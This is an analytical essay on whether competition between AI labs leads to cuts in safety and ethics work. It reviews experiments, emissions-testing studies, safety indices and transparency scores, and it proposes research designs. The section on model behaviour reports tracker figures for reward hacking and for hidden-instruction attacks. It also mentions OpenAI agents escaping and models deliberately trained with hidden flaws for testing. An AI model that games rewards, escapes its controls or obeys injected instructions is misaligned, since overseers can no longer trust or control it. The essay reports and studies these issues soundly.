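According to the race argument, competition leads companies to cut ethics and safety work, and those cuts make AI products more harmful. The cases provide some evidence for the first claim, mostly recordings, memos and dates, but very little for the second. Researchers have studied related questions more systematically, using experiments, inspection records, interviews and company scorecards, though some of this work is not about AI.

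### Competition and moral behaviour

*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known experiment in which people could give up money to prevent a mouse's death. More people were willing to do so when they decided alone than when they competed in a market. Later experiments with other designs gave conflicting results.

To find out how much the design matters, Huber and colleagues ran 45 online experiments at once, each designed by an independent research team and each with a competitive version and a control version. The teams had to pay participants real money and couldn't deceive them, but they chose how to create competition and measure moral behaviour. In January 2022, 18,123 people took part, about 400 in each experiment. Each person was randomly assigned to an experiment and to one of its two versions.

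Competition made behaviour slightly worse, by an average of 0.086 standard deviations, with a plausible range of about 0.03 to 0.14. A randomly chosen person who had faced competition would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen person who had not about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The results also depended heavily on the experiment's design. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly 30% of such experiments. A researcher who had run only one of the 45 experiments could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

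In one team's experiment, the losers of a number-guessing game became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners didn't change. The Conversation (2023) describes this as an exploratory result that nobody had yet replicated. The result resembles the AI race experiment in which falling behind led to less safe development, and Google's haste after ChatGPT appeared. But it could be due to chance, because when 45 teams look for patterns in their data, some will find one by luck.

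These experiments are weak evidence about AI labs. The participants had no colleagues, investors or product to launch. More importantly, the experiments test whether competition changes how morally people behave, and a race can be dangerous even if it doesn't. In the two-lab example, the leaders' values stay the same, and they go fast because it benefits them. The small average effect is therefore evidence against the idea that competition makes people callous, but not against the idea that it rewards haste.

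### Garages that pass dirty cars

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied private garages that New York State licenses to carry out its required car emissions tests. The price of a test is fixed, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less. But it can pass a car that should fail, and the grateful driver may return for repairs.

Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 garages and found that garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars. Each additional rival mattered less than the one before, but the effect continued up to the sixth. New garages responded to competition with more leniency than established ones did. Garages were less likely to become lenient if their customers were less likely to leave.

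Bennett and colleagues think it very unlikely that areas with many garages simply have cleaner cars, partly because pass rates rose only with the number of garages that could take customers away. They also used a change in 2004, when New York introduced a computer-based test for cars from 1996 onwards. A mechanic can cheat on the older tailpipe test by temporarily adjusting the engine, or even by testing a different car. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easier to manipulate, as we would expect if mechanics were cheating.

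The garages that test car emissions are a better guide to AI labs than the online experiments, because they are businesses and the people who breathe the pollution have no say in the transaction. But a lab tests its own model rather than a customer's property, and few of its customers ask it to test less, whereas drivers want their cars to pass.

An outside group that a lab pays to test its models is a closer counterpart to a garage. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists payment by the developer as a limit on the independence of such testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If evaluators come to compete for labs' business, a strict one could lose work to a lenient one. The auditors that the White House accord provides for could face the same pressure. New York's experience suggests that barring labs from choosing their own evaluators and using tests whose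 results are hard to manipulate could each partly solve the problem.

Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers in which fiercer competition was associated with more cheating. The researchers measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose. They used measurements that didn't come from laboratory tests, because Volkswagen had fitted its cars with devices that detected a test and changed how the engine behaved.

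Both studies concern legal limits on pollution, so researchers can define cheating precisely. But many of the safety measures AI labs have dropped were voluntary, so a lab that shortens its tests may not break any rule. This makes such cuts easier to make and harder for researchers to count.

### How ethics staff lose arguments

Interviews can show why a company might employ ethics staff and still ignore them. Ali and colleagues describe a "decoupling" of policies, practices and outcomes, in which a company can publish principles and hire people to apply them without changing its products much.

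Besides the lack of authority over launches, another cause is the way companies measure success. Suppose a product manager's bonus depends on a launch date and the number of new users, and an ethics adviser proposes a two-week delay to fix a fault that might hurt a small group. The delay would hurt the manager's figures, which don't count the harm it would prevent, so even a manager who cares about that group might refuse.

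Ali and colleagues call ethics workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because each has to build support within the company, much as a founder has to find investors. A reorganisation can therefore undo their work even without layoffs.

Those who object also take a personal risk, because the company asks them to criticise but gives them little protection when they do. Ali and colleagues found that this risk may be greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds, which they call ironic because AI ethics is supposed to protect such groups. The risk also makes silence hard to interpret, since a team that raises no objections may have found nothing wrong or may have learned not to ask questions.

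None of these mechanisms requires a rival, and companies had these problems before the chatbot race. In 2020, Rakova and colleagues were already interviewing practitioners about which company structures helped or hindered responsible AI, which structures they would prefer and how to get there. Competition can make the problems worse by making a two-week delay more harmful to a company, but removing competition wouldn't give ethics staff any authority.

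Interviews can't show how common each mechanism is or how much harm it causes. To measure these, researchers would have to compare similar products developed with and without an ethics adviser.

### Embedded staff or a central team

The interviews don't settle whether ethics staff do better inside product teams, where they hear about plans early, or in a more independent central team, which can notice the same fault in several products.

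Where reviewers sit in a company may matter less than who decides their pay and promotion. The New York garages were lenient because they depended on the drivers whose cars they tested, and a reviewer embedded in a product team can similarly depend on its manager. A central team can have the same problem if it reports to an executive who wants the launch even more than the product manager does.

The two arrangements can be combined. An ethics adviser could work with a product team every day but report to someone outside it, and have the right to take disputes to that person. Microsoft comes fairly close to this by using advisers in product groups and independent testers for high-risk products.

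Even an independent adviser needs someone senior who is willing to delay a product. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, from A to F. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4 for an A and 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the area scores.

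The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | about 2.3 | 2.28 | Slightly down |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
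| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | – |

Small changes in grades between the two editions mean very little, because the institute added indicators for military use and serious incidents, and one expert joined the panel. The experts also decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how far they disagreed. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score is only just below the 2.3 boundary between the two grades.

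xAI's fall is large enough to take more seriously. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and no procedure that connects a bad test result to a decision about release. But xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time, and the institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure.

The grades reveal little about staff cuts. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the months after it laid off more than 100 people who worked on privacy and product risk. The experts gave it credit for a more detailed safety framework. Those employees may have had nothing to do with the framework, but the grades show that a company can improve its published rules for frontier models while employing fewer people to check its other products.

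Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, although in February the company had dropped its unconditional promise to pause. One expert wrote that the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The other experts may have given more weight to the new version's detail and its provisions for outside review. The average grade doesn't show this disagreement over whether a detailed framework is worth more than a binding promise.

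The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. This finding is more useful than the scores because anyone can check it by comparing versions of the documents, and because it is evidence that competition affects written rules at several labs, whatever happened to their staff.

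OpenAI also disclosed in the survey that outside experts had finished their safety tests only after many of its employees had begun using the model. Outsiders could hardly have learned this otherwise. This timing matters more as labs let models do research and write code internally.

The institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI, and this affects what it measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company that behaved carefully but disagreed with the institute would lose some credit. None of the nine companies scored above D+ on plans for controlling future AI, though a panel with other views might have given higher grades.

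### The missing headcounts

The survey also asked companies with technical safety teams roughly how many full-time researchers and engineers worked in them. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described or named their teams without giving sizes.

OpenAI's list included Preparedness, the team it denied having disbanded that August. A list of names couldn't settle that dispute, but June and August headcounts using the same definition would have helped.

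Even an accurate count of safety staff doesn't show whether safety work is keeping up with deployment. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, concludes that work on responsible AI is growing, but not as fast as companies are deploying the technology. For example, a company might increase its safety staff from 100 to 150 while its AI products increase from 50 to 150. It could truthfully report 50% more safety staff, even though the number per product had fallen from two to one.

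### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their main general-purpose models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covered 13 companies. Seven submitted reports about themselves, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

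The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. For the 2025 edition, the researchers changed the indicators, made several of them harder to meet, and included DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The average could therefore have fallen even if no company disclosed less.

The ranking of the six companies that appear in all three editions is better evidence, because in any one year the researchers judged them all by the same indicators. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta fell from first to last between 2023 and 2025 and OpenAI fell from second to fifth, while AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, rose from fifth to first. Meta had published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model at the time.

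IBM received 95 points for transparency, and xAI and Midjourney received 14 each, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM isn't a leading competitor to build the most capable model, so it has less to lose by explaining how it builds its models. This fits the argument that competition makes secrecy more valuable. But Midjourney scored as low as xAI, even though it makes an image generator and isn't competing to build AGI.

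Exame reports that companies now disclose less about their training data. The reason could be fear of copyright lawsuits or fear of rivals, and the index can't distinguish between them. It also measures only disclosure, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe.

### How the models behave

Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker in late 2026 that compares how models behave when they act on their own. One test measures "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

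OpenAI had the best result a few months after it split up its Preparedness work and merged its safety and research organisations. This is evidence against the view that every such change makes the next model worse. But a model that cheats on its tasks is also a bad product, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to reduce cheating whatever happens to its safety teams. The company had also spent much of the autumn repairing its safeguards after its agents escaped.

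Google did much better when Gray Swan tested resistance to hidden malicious instructions. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, the best result in the test. Google's two results are for different models, since Argon is its flagship and Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to another line. Still, they show that one number can't sum up a lab's safety work, and that a study of staff cuts could reach opposite conclusions depending on which fault it counted.

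### Why nobody can isolate the effect of a cut

There are too few frontier labs for a simple comparison. Suppose one of eight similar labs closes its safety team and then has the worst safety record. That lab would rank last by luck alone one time in eight, which is far too often to count as proof. If four of the eight closed their teams and had the four worst records, luck would be a poor explanation, because the chance of that result would be 1 in 70. But that calculation assumes that the closures were unrelated to anything else that affects safety.

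Companies change many things at once. In the autumn of 2022, Twitter got a new owner, lost about half its staff and cut its ethics team within days. OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in 2026 while its models were becoming much more capable. A lab may also cut its safety team because it is in trouble, and that trouble can make its products worse even if losing the team does not.

Counting incidents is not enough to measure the effect of cutting a safety team, because the number of users also changes. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users is involved in 50 known serious incidents in a year. The company closes a safety team, and the next year there are 90 such incidents among 200 million users. The number of incidents has risen by 80%, but the rate per user has fallen by 10%.

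Neither figure shows the closure's effect. The newer model may be able to cause worse harm, and people may trust it with riskier tasks. The company may also find fewer incidents because the people who looked for them have left. A good safety team can make a company's record look worse for a while, as Twitter's audit did when it found a bias that an earlier test had missed.

### Studies that could

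Researchers could learn much more by comparing products within one company than by comparing companies. Meta is the obvious place to start because it conducts roughly 1,800 reviews a month and increasingly automates them. It could randomly choose half of the automated cases and have experienced people review those too. Six months after launch, outside experts who didn't know which products had received the extra review would look for serious faults.

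The experiment only adds reviewers, so nobody would have less protection than they have now. A new owner, a better model or a rival's launch would affect both groups equally, so such changes would not distort the comparison between them.

The experiment would have to be large but not impossibly so. Suppose that 6% of products turn out to have a serious fault after automated review and 4% when people check them too. With n products in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% standard of significance if

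n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.06 − 0.04)² ≈ 1,860.

That makes about 3,700 products altogether, which Meta would have within three months.

This method fails for disasters because they are rare. If the extra review halved the risk of a disaster from 2 in 10,000 launches to 1 in 10,000, each group would need about 235,000 products by the same formula. At 1,800 a month, Meta would need more than 20 years to fill both groups.

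Researchers would have to study severe risks indirectly. Labs can train models with a hidden dangerous flaw, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic planned to do in 2023. A lab could give such models, mixed with normal ones, to teams of testers who don't know which is which. Some teams would have ten people and others three, and some would have four weeks and others one. The share of flaws each team found would show how much staff and time matter. The experiment wouldn't show whether managers listen to what the testers find, so a lab would also need to record what happened after real warnings.

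A different study could test whether competition causes the cuts. Labs can't fully predict when a rival will release a better model, so researchers could compare the time allowed for testing before and after such releases. If a lab usually completes its planned 30 days of tests but cuts them to 15 whenever a rival has just released a better model, competition is the likely cause, because a general shortage of money wouldn't follow rivals' release dates so closely. The researchers would need the original plan as well as the final dates to distinguish a lab that responds to rivals from one that is always in a hurry.

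Companies would have to publish, or give to researchers in confidence:

- the number of full-time ethics and safety staff in each team every quarter, with one definition throughout and separate figures for people who were laid off, left or moved;
- the computing power promised to safety research and the amount it received;
- the planned and actual dates of each safety test, and who carried it out;
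- the number of reviews in which staff asked for a change or a delay, and how often managers overruled them;
- serious incidents, including those discovered internally, along with figures on how much people used each product.

Some of this would be awkward to publish, because test dates could reveal a launch to competitors and a count of overruled reviewers would help anyone suing the company. Companies can also easily inflate headcounts by giving existing employees new titles. Microsoft's headcount is hard to interpret because it mixes full-time and part-time responsible AI staff.

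The outside evaluators who now work inside OpenAI and Anthropic could collect the sensitive figures and publish only combined results. They would need access to the original staff lists and launch plans, and the right to publish an unwelcome result without the company's permission. OpenAI said in the institute's survey that evaluators may publish independently after it reviews their reports and possibly removes parts of them.
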